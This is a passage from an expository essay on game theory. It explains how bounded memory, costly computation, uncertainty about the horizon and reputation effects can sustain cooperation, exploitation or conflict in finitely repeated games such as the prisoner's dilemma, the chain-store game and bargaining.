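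Neyman's result is sometimes presented as being about players who cannot count to *N*. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), for example, states it for machines with at least two states but fewer than *N*. The result would be of little interest if it covered only such players, because few players are so limited. Seven bits of memory are enough to count to a hundred, and a person could do it with a pencil. In *Modeling Bounded Rationality*, Rubinstein (1998) calls the analysis of a similar case trivial, though he offers a partial defence by asking whether the reader has ever been told to turn right at the seventeenth intersection. Counting that far is a nuisance, but most people could do it if they had something to gain.

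### Neyman's theorem

Neyman's theorem applies even to machines with far more states than they need to count all *N* rounds of the game. For any whole number *k*, if the game is long enough and both machines have between *N*^(1/*k*) and *N*^*k* states, there is an equilibrium in which each player's average payoff per round is within 1/*k* of the payoff for full cooperation. The equilibrium is in mixed strategies, so each player picks a machine at random, with fixed probabilities.

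With *k* = 10 and the payoffs used so far, each player averages at least 0.9 points per round. If a million rounds is long enough for the theorem to apply, the permitted sizes run from about 4 to 10⁶⁰ states. A larger *k* allows a wider range of sizes and brings the players closer to full cooperation, but the game may have to be longer, and the theorem does not give the required length.

A player with 10⁶⁰ states could easily use a million of them to count to the last round and defect there. Neyman's players don't do this because each makes the other use its states to remember something else.

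### How players keep each other's memory busy

Rubinstein explains the idea with a simpler game, following Zemel's (1989) approach in *Small talk and cooperation*. In each round, two players choose whether to stop or continue. If both continue, each gets 3 points and they go on to the next round. If only one stops, that player gets 5, the other gets 0 and the game ends. If both stop, each gets 1. As in the prisoner's dilemma, players who know the number of rounds and have no limit on memory stop immediately.

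Now let the players also send each other meaningless messages. Suppose the game has 100 rounds and each machine can have 1,002 states. In the first round, each player sends one of 1,000 possible messages, chosen at random. In every later round, each has to repeat the message the other sent. If a player fails, the other stops the game.

To follow this plan, a machine needs one state for the start, one for stopping, and one for each of the 1,000 messages it might have to repeat, which uses up all its states. A player who wants to stop in round 100, for a gain of 2 points, has to count the rounds while still repeating the right message. Each state fixes the message the machine sends, so states that count rounds for one message cannot count them for another. Counting to the end after a single message takes about a hundred states, which the player can free up only by losing the ability to repeat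 about a hundred other messages.

On average, the player loses far more from this than they gain. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other player sends the message for which the machine can count, so the expected gain is 0.002 points. There is roughly a one-in-ten chance that the other player sends a message the machine can no longer repeat, in which case the game ends almost immediately and the player loses nearly 300 points. The expected loss is therefore close to 30 points.

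The prisoner's dilemma has no separate channel for messages, so Neyman's players use their moves as a code. Ten rounds of cooperating and defecting can encode 1,024 different messages. The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis built a similar equilibrium in 1994, and the University of Illinois slides set out its steps:

1. For the first few rounds, each player plays a random sequence of moves, which the slides call a business card.
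2. For the same number of rounds, the players even out any difference in score that the exchange has produced.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. They show that they still remember the cards by playing a sequence that combines the two. They then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the game ends.

One way to combine the players' cards is to cooperate where they match and defect where they differ. Both players then make the same moves, so neither exploits the other, and each has to remember the other's card to know what to play. If either makes a wrong move, the other defects for the rest of the game.

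Suppose the cards are ten moves long and the players cooperate for 490 rounds between checks. In a typical check they both defect in about five of the ten rounds, so they average about 0.99 points per round over the 500-round cycle. Each machine needs one state for every combination of the other player's card and a position in the cycle, which is 1,024 × 500, or about half a million. These states track the position within the cycle but not how many cycles have passed. So in a game of 10,000 rounds, a machine with just enough states for this plan makes the same moves in the last cycle as in the others.

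A player could still prepare to defect in the last round after one particular card. This would take about 10,000 states for that card instead of 500, so the player would have to give up on about 19 other cards. The player would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of gaining half a point, but a 19 in 1,024 chance of failing the first check and losing most of the roughly 9,900 points available. The full proof also covers cleverer ways of saving states, but the basic trade-off is the same.

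The players can fill very large memories by exchanging cards, which are sequences of moves, because each extra move doubles the number of possible cards. A card of about 200 moves has more than 10⁶⁰ possible versions, yet exchanging such cards takes up only a small fraction of a million-round game. More efficient codes help further. In *Codification schemes and finite automata*, Hernandez and Urbano (2008) used coding theory to improve on the limits in Neyman's later work.

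### How much memory is too much

If the number of states in the machines grows exponentially with the number of rounds, the card needed to fill them is about as long as the game itself, and the players run out of time to cooperate.

According to Halpern's *Computer Science and Game Theory* (2008), Papadimitriou and Yannakakis found that if both machines have at least 2^(*N* − 1) states, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round. With that many states, a player can respond separately to practically every sequence of the other's possible moves, so limited memory no longer prevents backward induction. They also found a condition that allows cooperation. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 3 points and at least one player has fewer than 2^(*cN*) states, where *c* = *ε*/(12(1 + *ε*)). If the game is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both players average more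 than 3 − *ε* points per round.

For *ε* = 0.1, *c* is about 0.0076. If 10,000 rounds is long enough, the players can average more than 2.9 points as long as one of them has fewer than about 6 × 10²² states. The number of states at which defection becomes the only equilibrium has 3,010 digits. These results don't cover the enormous range between the two limits, but any memory someone could build would be far below the upper limit for a game of that length. Memory limits matter much less in a short game, because 2^(*N* − 1) is only 512 for ten rounds.

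Cooperation is possible if just one player's memory is subexponential, which means that the logarithm of its number of states becomes negligible compared with the number of rounds, *N*, as the game gets longer. The other player's memory can be any size. Neyman proves this for all two-player games whose payoffs meet certain conditions, which the prisoner's dilemma satisfies.

Other researchers have limited the length of a player's program instead of its number of states. According to *Bounded rationality of restricted Turing machines*, Lacote showed in 2005 that players can sustain cooperation in finitely repeated games if and only if one of them uses a strategy whose shortest description is substantially shorter than the number of rounds. The condition is again much easier to meet in a very long game than in a short one.

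### Cooperation is only one of the equilibria

In *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998), Neyman extended the 1985 result by showing that when the memory limits are in the right range, the equilibrium payoffs of a long finite game approach the full set that the folk theorem allows. The cooperation result is therefore a special case of a folk theorem, and the same memory limits permit the lopsided outcomes possible in a game with no fixed end, such as one player regularly exploiting the other.

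Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium, because a machine that always defects needs only one state and is a best reply to itself however much memory the players have. In the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, by contrast, a small chance of a tit-for-tat player rules out the equilibrium of constant defection if the game is long enough. Limited memory makes cooperation possible but gives the players no reason to expect it. They still have to settle on a cooperative equilibrium, and the one Neyman constructed is much harder to find than defection.

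A large difference in memory can also hurt the player with less of it, although not in the prisoner's dilemma. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A player can break even on average by choosing at random each time. But once a player has picked a finite automaton, its moves against any given sequence of play are fixed, and an opponent with a large enough automaton can work out the pattern and win nearly every round. Elchanan Ben-Porath proved that the opponent's automaton must be exponentially larger to do this. If the opponent's advantage is smaller, the weaker player can still roughly break even in the long run. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with a one-state automaton can always defect and never get less than 0, so an opponent with more memory can't force a worse result.

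### Is this a plausible reason to cooperate?

The proof is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine people or firms cooperating for this reason, because they would have to exchange random sequences of moves and repeat them at exact intervals only to keep each other from counting. Rubinstein finds it artificial for players to use their actions as a language for coded messages. He also doubts that people's failure to defect in such games has much to do with the effort of remembering. He expects that people with plenty of time and ability would not stop cooperating at once, even in a game that isn't long. He thinks induction is routine for mathematicians but not part of ordinary human reasoning.

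The equilibrium is also fragile. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that noise will break a pattern designed to exhaust a machine's memory. In the business-card scheme, a player who misreads a single move during the first exchange ends up with the wrong card and fails the next check, and then both players defect until the end. Tit-for-tat between players who can't count to *N* is less fragile, but it requires players with very little memory.

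Another weakness is that the limits have to be fixed from outside. In *On Complexity as Bounded Rationality*, a set of lecture slides on the 1994 paper, Yue and Mengrui call the theorem fragile because a player with a larger machine could get a higher payoff. In a hundred-round game, for example, a player with 99 states who faces grim trigger would gain half a point from one more state. If more states were free, both players would want them, and the simplest form of the argument would fail.

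### When memory has a price

If each state a machine uses lowers its player's payoff, counting rounds may not be worthwhile. Rubinstein analyzes this for the stopping game described above, without messages. A machine that always continues needs one state, and a machine that stops in the last of *T* rounds needs *T*. The second earns 2 points more against a player who always continues, but the extra states cancel that gain if the penalty per state is at least 2/(*T* − 1). For 100 rounds that is about 0.02 points, and for 1,000 rounds about 0.002. With a smaller penalty, the only equilibrium without random choices is for both players to stop immediately. With a penalty of at least this size, there is also one in which both continue to the end. Any penalty, however small, therefore makes this second equilibrium possible if the game is long enough. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008)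 applies similar reasoning to the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a penalty for using memory can make tit-for-tat by both players an equilibrium.

In these examples, players save memory by not counting, but they could also save it by dropping the ability to punish, which can destroy cooperation. Rubinstein's 1986 paper shows this problem in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. His players care first about their average payoff. If two machines give the same payoff, they prefer the one with fewer states, as if maintaining each state slightly reduced their payoff, whether or not the machine used it.

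When two tit-for-tat machines play each other, they cooperate forever and never use the state in which they defect. Each player could therefore earn the same payoff with a one-state machine that always cooperates, which is preferable because it is simpler. But the other player does best to defect against a machine that always cooperates. So two tit-for-tat machines are not in equilibrium, and neither are two grim triggers. Rubinstein compares the loss of the unused state to the decay of institutions and human abilities that people do not use regularly.

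His solution also lets players replace their machines at any stage, so they can drop a state once they no longer need it. Lasting mutual cooperation is then impossible, and in the long run the players either both defect or take turns exploiting each other. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, players who take equal turns average 0.25 points each, compared with 1 for mutual cooperation.

Abreu and Rubinstein (1988), in *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, studied what happens if players choose a machine once and keep it. Cooperation is then possible again, but the players have to use their punishments before they can rely on them to deter defection. In an example from Rubinstein's book, both machines start by defecting. If the other player also defects in that round, each machine moves to a second state and cooperates until either player defects, which sends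 both machines back to the first state. Neither player can drop a state, because each machine uses both. With the payoffs above, a player who defects on a cooperator gets 1.5 and then 0 before cooperation resumes, instead of 1 and 1. This is a loss if the player values the next round at more than half as much as the present one.

Abreu and Rubinstein call the effect of such costs a "striking discontinuity". The folk theorem allows a huge range of outcomes without them, but with even the smallest cost, both machines must have the same number of states in equilibrium, and whenever one player switches moves, the other must switch too. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, or between exploiting and being exploited, but they cannot combine the two patterns.

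These conclusions depend heavily on what players try to economize on. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1990 that if players also want to limit the number of transitions between states, a measure of how closely they monitor each other, only defection remains in the prisoner's dilemma. But Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, found that the folk theorem holds again if players want to save memory and can choose their machines at random. Whether a player who wants to save memory will cooperate therefore depends on whether the saving comes from counting, punishing or watching the other player.

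### Nearly the best payoff, and a nearly known last round

Roy Radner suggested in the 1970s that cooperation might survive if players are satisfied with nearly the best payoff. In his ε-equilibria, nobody can gain more than a small amount *ε* by changing strategy. If both players use grim trigger, either can gain at most *a* − 1, by defecting in the last round. Averaged over the game, this is (*a* − 1)/*N* per round, or 0.005 points when *a* is 1.5 and *N* is 100. Players who ignore improvements of half a percent can therefore cooperate throughout.

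A player could have good reason to ignore such a small gain if taking it meant changing a habit or retraining staff. But Rubinstein objects that if *ε* is a fixed total for the whole game, the length of the game makes no difference. A player who would pass up half a point at the end of a hundred rounds should also pass it up in a single round, where few people would find the argument convincing. Radner's argument is stronger if *ε* is an average per round, since players must then ignore 0.5 in a one-round game but only 0.005 in a hundred-round game. Even so, a player in round 100 who considers only that round sees a gain of half a point. To keep cooperating, the player must still average that gain over the whole game, including the 99 rounds already played.

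The players may also be fully rational, with unlimited memory, but have slightly imperfect knowledge of *N*, the number of rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* gives three conditions under which the departure from common knowledge is small but still enough for cooperation. First, the players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin, which is a single round in an earlier version of the paper. Second, with probability 1 − *ε* they know it exactly, and their knowledge of each other's knowledge goes about *εN* layers deep. Third, the number of rounds differs from its expected value by an exponentially small amount.

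If *ε* is 1% and the game has about 1,000 rounds, there is a 99% chance that both players know exactly when it will end. Each also knows that the other knows this, and so on for about ten layers, but backward induction would need about a thousand layers. As in the three-state example of Kreps and colleagues, both players can know the truth and still cooperate because their knowledge of each other's knowledge doesn't extend far enough.

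Salmi (2024), in *Private Information about the Game Horizon*, found that players can also sustain cooperation when each privately knows a deadline by which the game must end, even if their deadlines are so strongly correlated that the last round is arbitrarily close to common knowledge. Salmi's main application is to business partners who may soon dissolve their partnership. It is much easier to believe that such partners are slightly unsure of each other's deadlines than that they exchange coded moves to fill up each other's memory.

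## Objection: a different irrational type gives a different outcome

The reputation argument depends on choosing tit-for-tat as the committed type. For example, if the only doubt is whether Row is committed to always defecting, backward induction works as before and both players defect in every round.

Fudenberg and Maskin proved a much more general result in the same 1986 paper as their folk theorem for open-ended games. By choosing the committed type, a theorist can make a game with a known last round produce almost any outcome that the folk theorem allows, however small the chance *p* of meeting that type. In the prisoner's dilemma, this covers any pattern of play that gives both players an average payoff above 0, including patterns where one player regularly exploits the other or both defect nearly all the time.

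### How to build a type for any outcome

Fudenberg and Maskin start with the outcome they want and work back to a type that produces it. They pick a pattern of moves that gives each player a higher average payoff than the equilibrium of a single round, where the payoff is 0 in the prisoner's dilemma. A committed player follows the pattern until either player departs from it, then defects for the rest of the game. Each player is committed with probability *p* and otherwise rational. If the pattern is mutual cooperation in every round, the committed type is a grim-trigger player.

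If one player departs from the pattern, the other concludes that the first is rational, since a committed player would have followed it. Both then defect until the end, which is an equilibrium of the remaining game.

Now take a rational player with *n* rounds left, when nobody has departed yet. Let *v* be the player's average payoff per round from the pattern. Departing earns at most *a* now and nothing afterwards. The player could instead follow the pattern until the other departs, and defect from then on. If the other player is committed, this earns *vn*. If the other is rational, the worst case is an immediate betrayal, which earns *b*, followed by 0 in every later round. The chance that the other is committed is at least *p*, because a player's reputation cannot fall while they follow the pattern. Following it is therefore worth at least *pvn* + (1 − *p*)*b*, which is more than *a* whenever

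*n* > (*a* − (1 − *p*)*b*)/(*pv*).

So a rational player follows the pattern at least until that many rounds remain. The number does not depend on the length of the game, so in a long enough game these last rounds hardly affect anyone's average payoff.

This works with any pattern that gives each player a positive *v*, even an unfair or inefficient one, but a smaller *v* means a longer closing phase. The theorem also covers games with more than two players, but each player must then rely on the chance that all the others are committed. With three players and *p* at 1%, that chance is 1 in 10,000, so the closing phase can be about a hundred times as long as with two players.

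### An unequal split

Suppose Row and Column repeat a cycle of nine rounds. Column always cooperates, while Row defects in rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 and cooperates in the other five. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = −1, Row earns 5 × 1 + 4 × 1.5 = 11 points per cycle and Column earns 5 − 4 = 1. Their averages per round are about 1.22 and 0.11.

A committed Row keeps to this schedule as long as Column has never defected. A committed Column cooperates as long as Row has defected only in the scheduled rounds. After any other move, each of them defects for good.

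Let *p* be 1%, and suppose that Column is rational and has 2,250 rounds left, or 250 cycles. If Row is committed, Column can earn 250 points by putting up with the exploitation. A 1% chance of 250 points is worth 2.5 points, and the 99% chance that Row is rational lowers this by at most 0.99, so Column can expect at least 1.51 points. Defecting now would earn him at most 1.5. He therefore keeps cooperating, although Row exploits him in almost half of the rounds.

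The table gives the closing phase for this pattern and two others. In the last pattern, the players cooperate once every hundred rounds and otherwise defect.

| Pattern | Row's average | Column's average | Rounds remaining before anyone departs, at most (*p* = 0.1) | The same for *p* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 24 | 249 |
| Row exploits Column in four rounds of nine | 1.22 | 0.11 | 216 | 2,241 |
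| Both cooperate in one round of a hundred | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2,400 | 24,900 |

In a game of a million rounds where each player thinks there is a 1% chance (*p*) that the other is the committed type, two rational players would follow the last pattern for at least the first 975,100 rounds and defect in 99% of them. If the committed type played grim trigger instead, they would cooperate for at least the first 999,751 rounds.

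Fudenberg and Maskin claim only that an equilibrium with the chosen outcome exists, but in the prisoner's dilemma the calculation above holds in every sequential equilibrium of their construction. Once someone has departed from the pattern, committed players defect whatever happens. Rational players then have nothing to gain from cooperating, so by backward induction mutual defection is the only possible continuation. In a long enough game, a small chance of these types therefore leads to the unequal split as surely as a small chance of tit-for-tat leads to cooperation.

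Rational players can always guarantee themselves a payoff of 0 by defecting, so a little irrationality cannot make them worse off than in the textbook outcome. But it may not make them much better off, and one player may get most of the benefit.

### Harsher threats

In the prisoner's dilemma, the lowest payoff that players can force on each other equals their payoff in the single-round equilibrium. In other games, players can hurt each other more than that. For example, two firms that choose how much to produce may both make a profit in equilibrium, but either could produce enough to eliminate the other's profit. In such games, a threat to return to the single-round equilibrium is too mild to support every outcome that the folk theorem allows. Fudenberg and Maskin's main theorem, for two players, uses a harsher threat.

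Their proof divides the game into three phases. In the first phase, which takes up nearly all of a long game, the players follow the chosen pattern. If either player departs from it, each holds the other to the lowest possible payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then they return to the pattern. A departure during the punishment restarts it.

Near the end, there would be no time left to carry out this threat, so it would unravel. In a short middle phase, the players therefore finish any punishment already under way but do not react at once to new departures. In the closing phase, if only the opponent departed during the middle phase, a committed player holds the opponent to the lowest payoff until the game ends. Otherwise, the players use the ordinary equilibrium of a single round. Fudenberg and Maskin make the closing phase long enough that even a small chance of this punishment outweighs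 anything a player could gain in the middle phase.

Fudenberg and Maskin also have to choose what players believe after an unexpected move. In the equilibrium, neither rational nor committed players depart from the pattern during the middle phase, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what to believe if someone does. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that the other player becomes certain that the person who departed is committed, which makes that person's later moves predictable. They acknowledge that the theorem fails if the other player instead becomes certain that the person is not committed.

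David Kreps objected that such equilibria may not survive stricter tests of which beliefs are reasonable. Committed players prefer to follow the pattern, so a departure looks more like a rational player's move. Fudenberg and Maskin answer by changing the committed type again, so that it occasionally makes a random mistake in the middle phase. Rational players make no such mistakes, so a mistake proves that a player is committed. This is logically sound, but it is hard to imagine a person who follows one rule for most of a game, makes mistakes only during a short stretch near the end and then takes revenge until the last round. The unequal split does not require such a player, because in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect after a departure whatever they believe about each other.

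Neyman's work on limited memory led to a similarly wide range of outcomes. Benoît and Krishna (1998) later derived several folk theorems from one result, including those for finite games, for players who accept nearly the best payoff, and for players unsure of each other's type. These small departures from the standard model all give players a threat that still works near the end of the game, which they can use to enforce a bad arrangement as well as a good one.

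### Are some types more plausible than others?

Fudenberg and Maskin suggest that anyone willing to treat some forms of irrationality as more plausible than others can judge an outcome by how plausible the type needed to support it is. Tit-for-tat is a plausible type because it is easy to state and follow. A player who tolerates exploitation in exactly four rounds out of nine, and retaliates forever after a fifth, seems much less likely.

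But the unequal split does not require such a player. If both players know that Column is rational and only Row might be committed, Column's calculation does not change, because it depended only on the chance that Row is committed. Row can then count on him to cooperate until about 2,250 rounds remain, so she has no reason to depart from the schedule until shortly before then. The exact schedule is not important either, because Column's average is positive as long as Row exploits him in fewer than half of the rounds. The outcome requires only the possibility that Row is someone who takes more than an equal share and ends the relationship if the other player resists. Such people are not obviously rarer than people committed to tit-for-tat.

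Aumann and Sorin (1989), in *Cooperation and Bounded Recall*, criticize the 1982 model for a related reason. In that model, a small chance that a player uses tit-for-tat leads rational players to behave like tit-for-tat players, so the cooperative rule is both assumed and derived. Aumann and Sorin would prefer to start with many possible types and prove that the players end up cooperating. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, also prefer not to restrict the set of possible types too much.

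Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9*, points out that types tailored to a particular outcome may be special cases. A broad set of types might still lead to a definite prediction. Two results from 1989 give such predictions, but neither applies to two patient players in a prisoner's dilemma.

### One patient player and many short-lived opponents

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, study one long-lived player who faces a series of opponents. Each opponent plays only once but sees all the earlier moves. Suppose there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is a type who always makes the move that a rational player would most like to commit to. Then, in every Nash equilibrium, a rational long-lived player who is patient enough gets almost as much as that commitment would bring, or more. This holds even if the opponents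 think many other types are possible.

An example from Mailath and Samuelson shows why. In each period, a firm chooses high or low effort, and a new customer chooses a customized or a standard product. The payoffs are as follows, with the firm's first:

| | Customized product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The firm always gains a point by making less effort. A customer does better with the customized product only if the chance of high effort is above one half. If everyone knows that the firm is rational, a patient firm can earn an average payoff anywhere from 1 to 2 in equilibrium.

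Now suppose there is a 1% chance that the firm is committed to high effort, and that a rational firm imitates this type in every period. Whenever a customer thinks high effort is less than 50% likely and the firm makes it anyway, the firm's reputation more than doubles. Six doublings would take it past 64%, and a seventh would take it above 100%, which is impossible. So at most about six customers choose the standard product, and the firm gets 2 from each of the rest. If the firm values each period at 99% of the one before, its average payoff is at least 1.88 even if those six customers come first. Its equilibrium payoff must be at least this high, because it can always choose to imitate the committed type. This is true whatever other types the customers consider possible.

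This result gives no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. An opponent who plays only once does best to defect whatever Row does, so the best single move Row can commit to is also defection. That guarantees her only the 0 she could get anyway. Committing to tit-for-tat would be more useful to her, but it can influence only an opponent who will also play the next round.

If the opponent stays, the proof no longer works. By repeating a move, Row can convince Column that she will keep making it if he carries on as before. Wolitzky stresses that Column cannot learn from this how she would respond if he changed his behaviour. In the unequal split, Column would like to show that he is a tit-for-tat player who will not put up with exploitation. To do so, he has to defect at least once, without knowing whether Row will then treat him better or defect for the rest of the game.

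Equal patience causes another problem. A more patient Row is willing to spend longer building a reputation, but a more patient Column also has more to lose by misjudging her and needs more convincing. Wolitzky describes an example that Cripps and Thomas published in 1997. Two players each get 1 if both choose option B and 0 otherwise, and each has a small chance of being committed to B. Their interests don't conflict, yet when they are patient enough and the chance is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which both average close to 0. The result for one patient player still holds in this game if one player is much more patient than the other, or if players see each other's moves imperfectly in a suitable way. But Wolitzky says that, in general, games in which two long-lived players build reputations are "not well-understood".

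### Forgetful types and common interests

Aumann and Sorin allow both players to be long-lived but consider only games with common interests, in which one outcome is better for both players than every other. In their simplest example, the players get 2 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and 0 if they choose differently. Repeating the game does not guarantee the better outcome, because it is still an equilibrium for both players to choose the second option forever.

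Each player then allows for a small chance that the other is an automaton with bounded recall, meaning that its moves depend only on the other player's last few moves. Tit-for-tat has bounded recall because it depends only on the last move. Grim trigger needs only two states but lacks bounded recall, because a single defection affects all its later moves. The players may disagree about which automata are likely, but each must give some chance to every rule that always makes the same move. Under these conditions, a long enough game has equilibria in which neither player randomizes, and in all of these both players get nearly the best payoff.

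Suppose the players were stuck on the second option. One of them could start choosing the first option every time, as one of the automata would. The other player would notice the unexpected move, conclude that the opponent was an automaton and experiment to find out which one. An automaton with a short memory can punish an experiment only briefly, so the player would lose little by experimenting compared with the gain from finding the best response. The best response is to choose the first option too, which gives each player a payoff of 2. Since the player who switched first would gain, staying on the second option was not an equilibrium.

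Automata with long memories can make such experiments too risky. In another of Aumann and Sorin's examples, the players are getting 2 each and could get 3. One possible automaton makes the move needed for 3, but if its partner ever joins in, it switches permanently to a move that gives both players 0. If this automaton is likely enough compared with the others, neither player risks joining in, and both keep getting 2. Aumann and Sorin conclude that rational players are less likely to cooperate where irrational people bear grudges. Fudenberg and Maskin's types bear grudges forever, so bounded recall would exclude them.

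Aumann and Sorin's result also depends on excluding random choices. In a game with the same payoffs as Cripps and Thomas's example, equilibria with random choices can give the players almost any average payoff from 0 to 1, even when all the automata are forgetful.

The prisoner's dilemma does not have common interests, because each player's favourite outcome is to exploit the other. Aumann and Sorin show the problem such a conflict can cause using the battle of the sexes, where two people want to go to the same place but disagree about which. Each can pretend to be an automaton that always goes to its own favourite place, and the other should then give in. They cannot both succeed, so there is no equilibrium without random choices. Aumann and Sorin conjecture that the same is true whenever no single outcome is best for both players, which would include the prisoner's dilemma.

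They do mention one encouraging calculation for the prisoner's dilemma itself. In 1978, Aumann and Mordecai Kurz, with help from Jonathan Cave, studied an endless game in which each player could remember only the other's last move, which leaves eight possible rules. They repeatedly removed any rule that was never better than some other rule and sometimes worse, until only tit-for-tat was left for both players. But the players themselves have limited memory in this calculation, so it does not show that rational players with full memories would cooperate because they suspect each other of being forgetful.

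## Objection: stubborn and aggressive types prolong conflict

In the 1982 model of Kreps and colleagues, a rational Row keeps cooperating because she would lose more by revealing that she is rational than she could gain from one betrayal. If the committed type she might be is hostile, the same reasoning leads her to keep fighting. Two other papers from 1982 used this reasoning to explain why a firm might start price wars that lose it money.

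### A chain store and its competitors

Both papers start from a game that Reinhard Selten published in 1978, which Trockel (1986) describes in *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*. A chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 by using the money elsewhere, and the chain earns 5 in that town. If the competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns.

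In town 20 the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market and the competitor enters. A price war in town 19 cannot change that, so the chain shares there too. By backward induction every competitor enters, and the chain earns 40 in total. Selten called this a paradox because it seems much more sensible for the chain to fight early. Trockel calculates that if the chain fought in the first seven towns and this kept out the next nine competitors, it would earn 45 from those nine towns alone.

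Kreps and Wilson changed one assumption. The competitors now think there is a small chance that the chain prefers fighting to sharing and so always fights. A rational chain still loses 2 by fighting in any one town, but if it ever shares a market, everyone learns that it is rational and every later competitor enters.

With Selten's payoffs, a competitor breaks even if the chance of a price war is one half, so it enters only if the chance is no higher than that. As with the firm that may be committed to high effort, the chain's reputation at least doubles each time it fights an entrant, which can happen only a few times. In Kreps and Wilson's solution, a competitor stays out if the chain's reputation is above (1/2)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of towns left, including the competitor's own.

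Suppose the chance at the start is 10%. This is above 1/16 but below 1/8, so competitors stay out until three towns are left. If a competitor entered in town 1, a rational chain would fight. Fighting would cost it 2 immediately, but it would then earn 5 instead of 2 in each of the next 16 towns, a gain of 48.

The competitor in town 18 enters. A rational chain now fights with probability 1/3, which makes the total chance of a price war 40%. If the chain fights, its reputation rises to 25%, and the competitor in town 19 is indifferent between entering and staying out. Over the whole game, a rational chain can expect 91 points instead of 40. Most of the competitors earn 1 when they could have earned 2 by sharing the market.

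A much smaller doubt has nearly as large an effect. If the chance is one in a thousand, competitors stay out until nine towns are left. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a grim-trigger player does not rule out constant defection even in a prisoner's dilemma of 900 rounds. The comparison is rough because the payoffs differ, but a reputation for toughness seems to need less doubt than a reputation for reciprocity. The chain builds its reputation by fighting anyone who enters, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma Column has to risk a betrayal to find out whether Row will reciprocate.

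The chain's threat usually keeps competitors out without a price war. In the example with a 10% chance, there is no price war in the first 17 towns and a 60% chance that there is none at all. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, use a slightly different model, in which the chain may be following a fixed rule of always fighting or always sharing. They find that as the chance of such a rule shrinks towards zero, price wars become vanishingly rare, but the threat can still keep competitors out. So a lack of open conflict is poor evidence that hostile reputations don't matter.

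When fights do happen in Milgrom and Roberts's model, it is often because a competitor's alternatives are so bad that entering is worthwhile even if a price war is certain. They cite the real case of ocean shipping, where early twentieth-century government studies found many instances of established lines using "fighting ships" to undercut new rivals. They admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines also meant to scare off later rivals.

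### When both sides have a reputation to protect

The competitors in Selten's game give in easily because each has only one decision to make. Kreps and Wilson also consider a single competitor who can enter again and again, and who might be tough too. A tough competitor gains from entering even if the chain fights. This gives a rational competitor a reason to keep entering, because the chain will give up if it becomes convinced the competitor is tough. Each side loses money in the fight while it waits for the other to give in.

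They solve a version in which both sides can give in at any moment. With Selten's payoffs, suppose there is a 1% chance that the competitor is tough and a 0.1% chance that the chain is. These chances happen to balance, because the chain has more to gain from winning, relative to what it loses by fighting, than the competitor does. Neither side gives in at the start, and the fight lasts on average for three eighths of the whole game. The expected losses from fighting cancel the expected gains from winning, so a rational chain can expect no more than it would have earned by sharing from the start, and a rational competitor no more than by never entering.

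If the chances are less evenly balanced, the side with the weaker reputation may give in at once. For example, if both chances are 1%, a rational competitor usually gives in immediately, and the fight has only about a 22% chance of starting.

Milgrom and Roberts think this model closely fits the price wars between two American coffee brands, Folger's and Maxwell House. The price wars began when Procter & Gamble introduced Folger's into eastern cities where Maxwell House was established, and they may have been central to Procter & Gamble's decision not to enter New York.

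### Bargainers who never lower their demands

Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, found the same kind of fight in negotiation. Suppose Ann and Bob must divide a dollar, and each demands more than half. Each has a small chance *p* of being stubborn, which means never accepting less than they demanded. A rational bargainer would rather give in than wait forever, but would prefer that the other give in first. Both lose by waiting, because a dollar next year is worth less to them than a dollar now.

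Let *x* be Ann's demand, *y* Bob's demand and *r* the yearly rate at which Bob discounts the future. If Bob gives in now, he gets 1 − *x*. By waiting, he loses interest on that amount at the rate *r*(1 − *x*), but if Ann gives in he gains an extra *x* + *y* − 1. In equilibrium these balance, so Ann must give in at the rate

*λ* = *r*(1 − *x*)/(*x* + *y* − 1).

Bob's rate has the same form, with his demand in place of hers in the numerator and her discount rate in place of his.

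Suppose Ann and Bob both demand 60 cents of a dollar and discount the future at 10% a year. Bob loses 4 cents a year by waiting and would gain 20 cents if Ann gave in, so Ann gives in at a rate of 20% a year, and Bob does the same. Two rational bargainers take about two and a half years to agree, and each can expect only 40 cents, which they could have had by giving in at once. Together they lose 20 cents of the dollar through delay.

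The longer Ann holds out, the more likely she is to be stubborn. If she doesn't give in at the start, her reputation reaches 100% after ln(1/*p*)/*λ* years, or 23 years in the example if *p* is 1%. A rational Bob would give in as soon as he was certain that she was stubborn. In equilibrium, both reputations must reach 100% at the same moment, so a bargainer whose reputation would take longer has to give in at the start with some probability. If that bargainer doesn't give in then, their reputation jumps, which makes up for its slower growth.

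The greedier bargainer is the weaker one. If Bob demands 70 cents and Ann still demands 60, he is offering her only 30 cents, so she loses little by waiting. He can therefore give in less often without making her lose patience, but then his holding out is weaker evidence that he is stubborn. His reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly than hers, so he gives in at the start with probability 1 − *p*^(1/4). The table shows rational bargainers' expected payoffs in cents.

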